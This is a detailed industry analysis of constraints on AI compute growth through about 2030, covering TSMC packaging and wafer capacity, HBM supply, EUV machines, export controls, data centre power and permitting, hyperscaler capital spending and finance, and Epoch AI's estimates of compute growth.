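| Capacity at the end of 2026, per month | Total for 2026 | Increase over 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.02 million | 58% |
| 125,000 | 1.17 million | 81% |
| 140,000 | 1.26 million | 95% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 240,000 wafers, enough to package about 3.7 million B200s. Mizuho's forecast is the most recent, and forecasters have tended to raise their numbers, so the lowest set of forecasts is probably out of date.

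*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports industry talk that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity will reach 200,000 wafers a month or more in 2027. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, a short wait compared with the time needed to build a memory factory. But in July 2026 TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among equipment makers. A machine ordered in August would arrive between March and May 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would then have to install and test it.

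TSMC's comments suggest that packaging was still very scarce in mid-2026. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). This counts against the view of some analysts in the spring that the shortage was already easing. Wei also welcomed Intel's rival process, EMIB-T, because it would let TSMC sell wafers that it lacked the capacity to package.

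EMIB-T joins chips with small silicon bridges inside the substrate, so it doesn't need a full interposer. Wei said the technology looked good "according to the newspaper", so he was apparently relying on press reports rather than experience. Two other alternatives are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, which package chips for other companies. ASE already handles some of the later steps of CoWoS. Amkor began building a $7 billion site in Arizona in October 2025 and plans to start production there in early 2028, too late to help with the current shortage.

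Larger packages will use up some of the new capacity. Chip designers measure packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC is now mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and 14-reticle versions, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. By area alone, a CoWoS wafer has room for 16 five-reticle packages but only five 14-reticle ones. The real numbers are lower because large rectangles leave unused space at the edge of a round wafer. To control costs, TSMC is also working on CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels.

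If packages stayed the size of the B200's, 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month would need about 206,000 logic wafers. TSMC's entire 3 nm output was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Some accelerators will use other processes, and larger packages will need less logic per CoWoS wafer. Still, if TSMC reaches 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month, logic could easily become scarcer than packaging.

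### Advanced wafers and the machines that print them

TSMC began 2026 with a capital expenditure budget of $52 billion to $56 billion and raised it in July to $60 billion to $64 billion. About 70% to 80% of the budget goes to advanced processes, and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other needs. Wei attributed the increase mainly to higher demand but also mentioned the rising price of machines, so part of the increase will not add capacity.

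In October TSMC left its capital spending budget unchanged while raising its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It gave no spending figure for 2027, saying only that its spending from 2026 to 2028 would be well above that of the previous three years. For 2027, Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, while a Bloomberg survey of analysts averages $75 billion.

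TSMC is adding 3 nm factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. A new one in Tainan should start mass production in the first half of 2027, followed by the second Arizona factory in the third quarter. Another in Tainan should start in the first half of 2028, and Japan's second factory around the same time or later that year. The company has also been converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work, which is quicker than building a factory but reduces capacity for 5 nm and 4 nm chips, including Blackwell.

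Capacity for the next process, 2 nm, should more than double in 2027. The process accounted for 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% in the second. New demand for 2 nm is coming from phones and data centre processors as well as accelerators. Wei said that AI agents had increased demand for ordinary processors, which AI data centres use alongside accelerators.

AI companies still have some room to bid for wafers now used for phones, but less than before. Smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, or about $9.8 billion, compared with 68%, or $31.8 billion, for high-performance computing, which includes AI chips. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their share, high-performance computing could grow by only about 8%. The research firm Omdia says Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Apple have already reserved most of TSMC's 2 nm and 3 nm capacity.

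Every new factory for these processes needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. ASML sold 48 in 2025, four more than in 2024. If each machine can print 100,000 layers a month and a 3 nm wafer needs 20 EUV layers, one machine supports 5,000 wafers a month. The 48 machines sold in 2025 would then support 240,000 wafers a month, almost twice TSMC's 3 nm output at the end of that year.

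On these rough numbers, lithography seems unlikely to be the tightest limit in 2027. But TSMC competes for the machines with Samsung and Intel, which need them for logic, and with all three HBM makers, which use them for DRAM, so a boom in memory factories leaves fewer for logic. On TSMC's July call, an analyst mentioned that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028, and TSMC said it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion. In October it described equipment supply as tight, though it had reserved what it needed well in advance.

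### Why manufacturers build less than customers ask for

Wei believes each of his customers tells him the truth about its needs, but he said in July that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans to win. If three companies each expect half of a market, their combined orders are 50% too high. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and sends teams to check whether American data centres are under construction and have power.

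Building a factory generally takes three to five years. Wei says it takes more than five years to develop a technology, prepare capacity and reach high volume. TSMC's latest factory in Tainan should take under two years from announcement to production, but it will use a process the company already knows well, on an established site. Even a factory built that quickly must be kept busy long after it opens. Bajarin says chipmakers fear being stuck with capacity they can't use "seven or eight years from now".

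Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and runs for eight years, earning $10 billion a year in a shortage and $1 billion a year in a glut. It earns $26 billion in total if the shortage lasts two years after the factory opens, but $8 billion if the shortage ends before it opens. To expect to break even, the maker needs to be at least 67% sure that the shortage will last those two years, and it has to decide about three years before the factory opens. Rasgon thinks chipmakers have almost no idea of real demand that far ahead, partly because customers double-order when lead times grow.

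A large maker also has to consider how new supply affects the price of everything else it sells. SK hynix had sales of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026. A 10% fall in its prices would have reduced its profit by about 10.5 trillion won in that quarter. That is an annual rate of $27 billion, most of the $38.1 billion it has committed to new factories. SK hynix therefore has reason to expand slowly even if it is confident that demand will last, although it then risks losing customers to Samsung and Micron.

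Lack of money isn't limiting the memory makers. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won (roughly $65 billion) to shareholders for 2026, and Micron intends to return all its excess cash over time. TSMC's budget is about 35% of its expected 2026 revenue, while Micron's planned spending is at most about 20% of its revenue for the same months, assuming its sales don't fall. Higher prices have inflated Micron's revenue, so this comparison makes it look more cautious than it is, but it clearly could spend more.

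A budgeting rule that protects SK hynix in downturns may also have slowed its response to the boom. TrendForce cites a report that the company keeps capital expenditure near the mid-30s as a percentage of sales, using a three-year average. The averaging delays spending increases when sales jump. If sales were 100 in each of two years and then rose to 300, a 35% rule would allow spending of 58, or only 19% of the latest year's sales.

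SK hynix is still cautious in its current plan, but in a different way. It will build the outer structures of its Yongin and Cheongju factories early, but open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines as demand requires. This lets it respond faster to a shortage, or stop before it has paid for most of the equipment.

### What buyers offer in return

HBM buyers have good reason to want more capacity than they expect to use. At Blackwell prices, a B200 earned Nvidia at least $22,500 in gross profit, assuming a 75% margin, and contained about $2,900 of HBM. Losing the sale of one chip for lack of memory therefore cost Nvidia about as much as eight unused sets of memory. Even if HBM prices doubled, an unused set would cost much less than a lost sale. The memory maker earns none of the profit on the accelerator, so it has no reason to build the extra capacity unless the buyer pays for it.

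Micron's finance chief said that contracts with deposits and minimum payments gave the company enough visibility into demand to justify spending on new buildings. But most of these contracts run only to 2030 or 2031. Micron's second Idaho factory will produce its first wafers in late 2028 and may not reach full output until well into 2029, which leaves perhaps a year or two of guaranteed demand after that. Customers of both Micron and SK hynix have asked for longer agreements, which would cover more of a new factory's life.

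Another response is to build a factory without the established makers, as Elon Musk plans to do with his Terafab project. TSMC said in October that it was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity if TSMC ran the factory. TSMC's Wei had earlier warned that there was "no shortcut" for newcomers. Terafab is unlikely to add much supply soon, but it may push TSMC to expand faster. Wei said in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others.

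### How long the shortages may last

Omdia expects shortages of HBM, packaging and advanced wafers to last until at least 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says*. It cites slow deliveries of packaging equipment and limited output at the equipment makers ASML and Tokyo Electron. It also expects chip revenue to grow 94% in 2026, mostly from memory. Since Micron expects the industry to ship only about 25% more DRAM that year, much of that growth must come from higher prices.

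The makers expect the shortages to last longer, but their forecasts also help them sell multi-year contracts. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he is not sure whether it will dip before then. Robert Sanders, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, said in July that he and his colleagues assumed demand for 3 nm and newer wafers was 30% to 50% above supply and that TSMC could close the gap in three or four years. Wei would say only that the gap was "very big".

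How soon the shortage ends depends on how fast supply and demand grow, and nobody knows either rate. If demand is 40% above supply, the shortage would end in three years if supply grew 40% a year and demand grew 25%. It would never end if demand also grew 40% a year, and it would end at once if customers cut their plans by 30%.

A sudden end of that kind is the main alternative to Omdia's forecast. Bajarin expects the shortage to continue until the industry has built enough compute, "or it's a bubble, and it crashes". Financial markets had become less confident by October, when SK hynix stopped preparing a share sale for its subsidiary Solidigm because of market volatility and falling chip stocks. That change to one company's financing plans is weak evidence about memory orders, which were still rising.

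Some people also expect owners to sell large numbers of older accelerators second-hand, and these would compete with new chips. Rasgon doubts it because owners still use old chips profitably. OpenAI said in late 2025 that it was still serving users on Nvidia chips released in 2020.

### Export controls and Chinese supply

American export controls divide the industry into two supply chains. Companies in China cannot freely buy the best accelerators, HBM or the machines to make them. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, therefore prints its most advanced chips with older machines that need several passes for a single layer, which takes longer and leaves more room for errors.

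Huawei designs China's best-known accelerators, the Ascend series, and relies on SMIC to make them. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. At roughly 0.8 H100e each, that would be 480,000 H100e, or about 25% of the computing power in the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Huawei has since announced newer chips, and its actual 910C output may differ from the plan, but output would have to be many times higher to change the worldwide total much.

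Memory may limit Huawei more than logic does. Each 910C uses eight stacks of HBM. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, enough for 875,000 chips if Huawei received all of them, so stockpiles could have covered the 2026 plan. Once the stockpiles run out, Huawei will depend on Chinese suppliers. It announced its own HBM in 2025, and CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has been developing HBM too. Both started years behind the Korean makers.

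CXMT could help sooner with ordinary memory, which is easier to make without EUV machines. Every phone or PC that uses its DRAM leaves a little more for other buyers, although the Korean and American makers would not necessarily use the freed capacity for HBM. Export policy can tighten HBM supply when it lets Nvidia sell older chips to China, because those chips use HBM that newer ones need.

### Which input is likely to bind

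The table covers only the parts of an accelerator, so it does not show whether buyers will have enough power and buildings to use the finished chips. It is also based on the assumption that AI demand keeps growing.

| Period | Likely binding input | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | HBM, with packaging close behind | Customers ask SK hynix for over twice its HBM; TSMC says packaging limits its customers' growth | High that both are scarce, moderate that HBM is scarcer |
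| 2027 | HBM, then 3 nm wafers | Most new memory factories add little before 2028, while packaging capacity could grow by more than 40% | Moderate |
| 2028–2030 | Memory at first, then possibly advanced wafers or EUV machines | New memory factories reach full output during these years, and makers can still speed up or delay the machines for them | Low; a fall in demand could leave all of them in surplus |

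## Construction, power and finance records

A shortage of finished buildings, power or money can leave accelerators idle, and their buyers may eventually order fewer of them.

### From sale to first use

A chip designer can record a sale months before anyone uses the chip. After a server maker builds the chips into racks and ships them, technicians connect the power, cooling and network cables and test the whole cluster. *GPU Cluster Acceptance, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes the last step, in which the customer confirms that the racks have passed the tests in the contract. The monthly fee starts that day. If the racks fail, the cloud company gets its money later and may have to refund a prepayment.

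By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Nobody outside the industry knows how many of those chips were running. If installation takes one quarter, only the chips sold by the end of September were running, or about 16 million H100e. If it takes two, the figure is about 12 million.

The share of idle chips depends on growth as well as on installation time:

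*share in operation ≈ 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor ^ delay in years)*

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a one-quarter delay in starting up chips leaves 76% of all chips in operation and a two-quarter delay leaves 58%, close to Epoch AI's figures of 80% and 60%. If the stock grew by only 30% a year, a one-quarter delay would leave 94% in operation. A large number of uninstalled chips is therefore normal in a fast buildout, and it would shrink by itself if growth slowed.

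CoreWeave, a neocloud, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. That supports the shorter delay, but CoreWeave starts counting when it receives the hardware, which can be some time after Nvidia records the sale. Companies without a finished building wait longer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings.

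### Tracking sites with satellite images and permits

Owners rarely publish how much computing power a data centre contains, so researchers have to estimate it. Large sites remove heat with rows of chillers or cooling towers, which are visible in satellite images. Researchers count these units, estimate how much heat they can remove and work out how much electricity the computers inside can draw. They make a second estimate from permits for backup generators.

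Suppose the cooling equipment at a site can support 300 megawatts of computers. A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so the site can cool about 2,100 racks, or 390,000 H100e. If it held H100s instead, at about 1.3 kilowatts each including their servers, the total would be 230,000. Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so researchers also rely on company announcements and news reports. Owners may also install cooling equipment before the chips arrive.

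In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024:

| Date | Largest site | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 H100e |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 H100e |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 470,000 H100e |
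| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 H100e |
| July 2026, projected | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million H100e |
| October 2027, projected | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million H100e |
| January 2028, projected | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million H100e |

Epoch AI made the projections in June 2026, and by November it did list Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre. The later projections imply slower growth than the seven-month trend. Starting from 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, that trend would reach about 6.5 million by January 2028, compared with the projected 3.7 million. Some of the difference may come from sites not yet announced.

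The record for a single site's power capacity doubled more slowly, every ten months. Computing power grew about 3.3 times a year and power capacity 2.3 times, so the largest sites got roughly 40% more computing from each watt every year. Better chips therefore reduce the need for new power connections, but come nowhere near eliminating it.

### Announced dates and actual ones

The biggest sites have opened fairly close to schedule. Microsoft said in September 2025 that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin would start up in early 2026. Epoch AI lists the site as having no computing power on 28 January and the equivalent of 450,000 H100 chips on 16 April.

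OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has run a few months late. In March 2025 its builder, Crusoe, expected to connect power to the first two buildings by mid-2025 and to the other six in mid-2026. Epoch AI recorded no computing capacity there on 28 June 2025 and 130,000 H100e on 26 September. By late May 2026 the campus had reached 510,000 H100e, about half its planned capacity, and Epoch AI expected the rest in November. Part of the gap is the time needed to install chips, since Crusoe's dates are for power and Epoch AI's are for working chips.

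Smaller developers may do worse. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported a warning in July that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could arrive late. That is an upper limit, not a count of late projects. A delay of a few months also matters much less than a cancellation, because the chips still get used.

### Grid power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that, under governments' stated policies, the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, about double their current use. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

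Chip designers appear to be planning for faster growth than that. Data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, so the increase is about 515 TWh, or a constant 59 gigawatts, of which AI's share is about 44. Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2027 and 2028 corresponds to about 35 gigawatts of systems, at $25 billion per gigawatt in the first year and $40 billion in the second. If those systems drew 80% of their maximum power on average, they would take up nearly two thirds of AI's share in two of the five years, before counting Google's and Amazon's chips.

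This calculation is rough, partly because some of Nvidia's revenue comes from other products. But unless many of the new chips replace old ones, either electricity use will exceed the IEA's projection or chip sales will level off well before 2030.

Connecting a site to the grid can take much longer than building it. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, warned developers of large data centres that they might wait up to seven years for power. The IEA found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support. Some of these projects are probably duplicates, since a developer can apply for power in several places and build only where it is offered an early connection date.

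Utilities also lack equipment. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025, or about two and a half years. If a developer orders one only after getting its building permit, the transformer may arrive after the building is finished.

A late power connection costs a data centre's owner revenue. NEXTDC, an Australian data-centre company, removed about A$140 million of contracts from its forecast for the year to June 2027 when work on the power line to one site stalled, according to *AI Data Centers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

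### Generating power on site

A developer that can't wait for the grid can build its own power plant. SpaceXAI started Colossus 1 in 2024 partly on gas turbines mounted on trailers, and OpenAI's Abilene campus has its own gas plant.

The main argument for doing this is that power is cheap compared with chips. A large gas plant costs very roughly $2.5 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia earns about $40 billion from the equipment that a gigawatt can run. If that equipment lasts five years, each year it stands idle wastes about $8 billion. An owner would pay more than the plant's full price to start one year earlier, even if its electricity cost more than the grid's.

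But turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers of large turbines, expected to end 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations. It planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026, so a customer without a reservation could wait around four years. Smaller turbines, gas engines and fuel cells arrive sooner, but their electricity usually costs more.

A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. If five 200-megawatt turbines supply one gigawatt, the owner needs at least a sixth turbine to cover a breakdown, and probably a seventh for maintenance. The site also needs a gas pipeline and air-quality permits. In Memphis, environmental groups counted 35 turbines at Colossus 1 before the county issued a permit for 15 in July 2025.

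On-site generation works best as a temporary supply until the grid connection arrives. It can bring a few large sites into use a year or two early, and the owner can keep the turbines as backup afterwards. It is a less convincing solution for the whole industry, because meeting 44 gigawatts of extra demand would take more than two years of GE Vernova's entire planned output, and utilities want those turbines too.

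### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

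The results fit national surveys. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* cites a March Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. It also cites Pew surveys in which the share of respondents who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer.

So far, opposition has stopped few of the largest projects. The same website's hand-checked list had eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects in mid-November, compared with 96 large sites that Epoch AI listed as running or under construction. The list is probably incomplete, and it leaves out developers who gave up before announcing anything. Sites due to open in 2027 generally have their permits already, so the votes matter more for projects planned for 2028 and later. Developers can move to other towns, but places with spare grid capacity are limited.

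### Capital expenditure and cash flow

Until recently, hyperscalers paid for the buildout mostly with cash from their existing businesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their cash capital expenditure. Operating cash flow, the money a business brings in before it pays for investments, had been growing about 23% a year, while capital expenditure grew about 70%. If these trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

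The date is sensitive to the choice of starting point for the trends, which can move it anywhere between the second and fourth quarters. It would also come about a quarter later after adjusting for seasonal sales. But the four companies that have reported results for the third quarter did spend more than they took in:

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Expected capital expenditure, 2026 |
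|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | −$26 billion | $720–740 billion |

The spending figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and the cash flows from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (Yicai, 2026). Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus cash capital expenditure. The spending column also includes some equipment that the companies lease rather than buy.

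Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative sooner than Epoch AI's trends implied (early 2027 for Alphabet and late 2027 for Meta). But one quarter can be misleading, because Alphabet's included a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of TPUs to sell to other companies. Over the latest 12 months, the four companies' combined free cash flow was still positive at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion, according to Herrera (2026) in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*.

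These companies can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because they pay for chips at once but subtract the cost from profit over several years. All five hyperscalers were profitable when Epoch AI studied them. The gap between spending and operating cash flow does limit how long spending can keep growing at its recent rate. Suppose capital expenditure reaches $770 billion in 2026, Stewart's figure for the current trend, and operating cash flow is the same. If spending then grew 70% a year and cash flow 23%, the companies would need about $360 billion from other sources in 2027 and more than $1 trillion in 2028.

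Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives an average analyst forecast of about $1.1 trillion in hyperscaler capital spending for 2027, followed by three years of almost no growth. Such forecasts have been far too low before. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Analysts may be forecasting little growth for 2029 and 2030 only because they have no better information than the companies' current plans.

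### Debt, leases and new shares

Hyperscalers are raising more outside money. The five largest issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America. In 2026 Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold more bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Hyperscalers are also using large leases (FactSet, 2026).

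Leases can keep part of a data centre's cost out of a company's capital expenditure for years. Fitzgerald writes that Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors own the rest, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations. The purchases alone equal more than four and a half years of its capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, though they also include energy and goods for resale.

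Yicai reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six large companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by about 2029. Companies with good credit can probably borrow enough to cover a gap of that length. In August 2026 Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. According to Herrera, Anthropic has since disclosed at least $389.9 billion of compute commitments, or almost five years of revenue at its October rate. To meet them, it will need either much higher revenue or more money from investors.

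### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more cautious in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their largest one-day drop since the company went public. The companies that depend most on outside money did worst. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that between 30 September and 6 November CoreWeave's shares fell 46.7% and those of two other neoclouds, IREN and Nebius, fell 47.1% and 45.1%. Nvidia fell 18.3% and the Nasdaq Composite index 8.5%. Chip shares kept falling, and an index of them lost a quarter of its value in the two months to the end of November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

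A lower share price makes it more expensive for a neocloud to fund construction. IREN could have raised $1 billion by selling about 24 million shares at its late September price, but it would have needed to sell 46 million in early November. Lenders usually want some of the owners' money in a project before they lend, so a neocloud whose share price has fallen may have to buy fewer chips or find a customer who pays in advance.

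IREN did find such a customer. On 5 November it announced a five-year contract in which the customer prepays 90% of the cost of the chips, and its shares rose 20% the next day. Under its earlier contract with Microsoft, the prepayment covers only a third of that cost. Customers with cash can therefore keep some neocloud projects going when investors withdraw, but they then share the risk of delays.

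### How long a chip has to earn money

The return on all this spending depends heavily on how long the chips remain useful. The yearly income that an owner needs from a chip is

*yearly income = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

where *r* is the return that the owner wants and *n* is the chip's useful life in years. The table assumes a chip that costs $40,000 with its share of the server, a 10% return and a customer for 80% of all hours. It leaves out electricity, staff and the building.

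| Useful life | Yearly income needed | Rent needed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $9,200 | $1.31 |
| 4 years | $12,600 | $1.80 |
| 3 years | $16,100 | $2.30 |

An owner who sets the rent expecting to use a chip for six years will charge far too little if it is useful for only three. Construction delays have a similar effect, because newer chips come out while the old ones sit in storage. If a chip becomes obsolete after four years and spends the first six months in storage, the owner needs to charge about $2.11 an hour instead of $1.80.

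Alphabet spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment over six years. It spent roughly $33 billion on them in the third quarter, which will reduce its profit by about $5.6 billion a year. If the equipment lasted only four years, the reduction would be $8.4 billion. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of change in AI.

Rental prices support the longer estimates, since the four-year-old H100 still rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026, but a glut could change that quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that new data centres would pay for themselves quickly at early 2026 prices and usage. They also warned that frequent chip replacement, combined with uncertain demand, could become a risk to the wider economy within a few years.

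### How delays reach chip orders

A customer whose building is late can take delivery of its chips and store them, or ask the seller to delay delivery. In a shortage, these delays shorten the seller's queue before they reduce its sales. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 racks a month and has customers for 130. If late buildings cause customers to postpone 20 racks, Nvidia sells those racks to someone else and still ships 100. If they postpone 50, it ships only 80.

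Nvidia forecast 75% growth for fiscal 2028, while its customers' forecasts implied a doubling. The difference gives some idea of how long the queue is. If the customers' forecasts were accurate, customers could postpone an eighth of their purchases before Nvidia missed its target. If the forecasts were inflated, the margin would be smaller.

The clearest documented deferral is Microsoft's. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion, and cut its forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (金融界, 2026) reports that some of the GPU capacity Microsoft had planned to rent from other companies had slipped into the first half of 2027. Microsoft didn't name the companies. Business Insider used satellite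 images to trace the delays, according to *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (ServerNews, 2026).

IREN's site in Childress, Texas, where Microsoft has agreed to rent servers for $9.7 billion over five years, is one of those running late. 信報's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出* cites a report by The Information that the project had fallen behind and that IREN was under pressure from rising borrowing costs. IREN blames a network upgrade that Microsoft requested. It now expects to reach its revenue target in January or February 2027 instead of at the end of 2026, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). IREN benefits from attributing the delay to Microsoft's request, but it also said it would owe no penalty, which would make more sense if Microsoft had asked for the change.

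The $5 billion is about 3% of Microsoft's planned spending for the year. It may not reflect any drop in chip orders, because Microsoft counts some rented capacity as its own capital expenditure once the capacity is ready, and the neocloud may already have bought the chips. Microsoft still expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter.

Microsoft has also abandoned three projects with the neocloud Nscale, according to 格隆汇's *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (2026). In October it withdrew from one of them, a plan to rent a British data centre, after delays in connecting the site to the grid. Bloomberg reported that some Microsoft executives felt "buyer's remorse" about such deals and were debating whether to sign more. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* contrasts Nscale's large backlog of contracts with the sites it has yet to build.

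These are cancelled leases, and neither company has announced that it cancelled chip orders as a result. Microsoft could use the same number of chips elsewhere. Nvidia raised its growth forecast in November, after both the deferral and the Nscale withdrawals, so it evidently did not expect them to reduce its sales. If delays became common, TSMC would probably plan less capacity, since it checks on the progress of American data centres.

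Scarce power can also increase chip orders. A data center owner who can't get more megawatts can replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. By Epoch AI's index, a GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100 while drawing about one and a half times as much power. Replacing the H100s at a full site would therefore raise its capacity for agents about 17-fold without a new grid connection. It would also retire the H100s early, unless their owner found power for them elsewhere.

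## Measured trends and forecasts of total compute

Every accelerator sold adds to the world's computing power. Chip designers rarely publish how many they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue.

### From revenue to a growth rate

For each quarter, Epoch AI estimates how much of a designer's AI revenue came from each type of chip, divides that by the chip's price and converts the result to H100e. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000. At the assumed price of $25,000, those chips brought in $19.8 billion. If the real price was 10% higher, Nvidia sold about 9% fewer chips than estimated.

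Company disclosures sometimes reveal errors in chip estimates. After Epoch AI fixed a bug that had set Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 prices too high, its estimate of the number of H100s and H200s exceeded what Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the estimate almost back to its original level. Its estimates for other designers have changed more. In January 2026, it raised its estimate of the total computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, mainly because it now thought Google had switched to newer chips sooner. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%.

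Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales in H100e. In January 2026 it estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), which means doubling every seven months. Epoch AI presents this as growth in total computing capacity, but the line is fitted to quarterly sales, which are additions to that total. If sales grow at a steady rate for several years, total capacity ends up growing at the same rate, so the difference matters only when sales growth changes.

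The data include Nvidia from the start, Google from late 2022, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei from early 2024. Epoch AI thinks the gaps hardly affect the growth rate, because the companies added later made less than 10% of chips when they were added. But in Epoch's table, they supplied about 25% of the computing power sold in the quarter they were added. From the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, the table's total grew about 3.4-fold a year, and Nvidia's sales alone grew about 2.9-fold. Fast growth in Google's sales explains some of that difference, but the late additions probably also push the estimate up a little.

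### Whether growth is slowing

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a lower figure. The computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The two estimates agree better than they seem to, because the earlier one includes 2023. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth gives an average of

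*(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3 times a year*

Most of the slowdown therefore happened around the start of 2024, as the first rush for H100s ended. There are some signs that growth has slowed further since then, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026. It took in $20 billion from Vera Rubin in the following quarter, so sales for late 2026 should show whether the lull was the cause.

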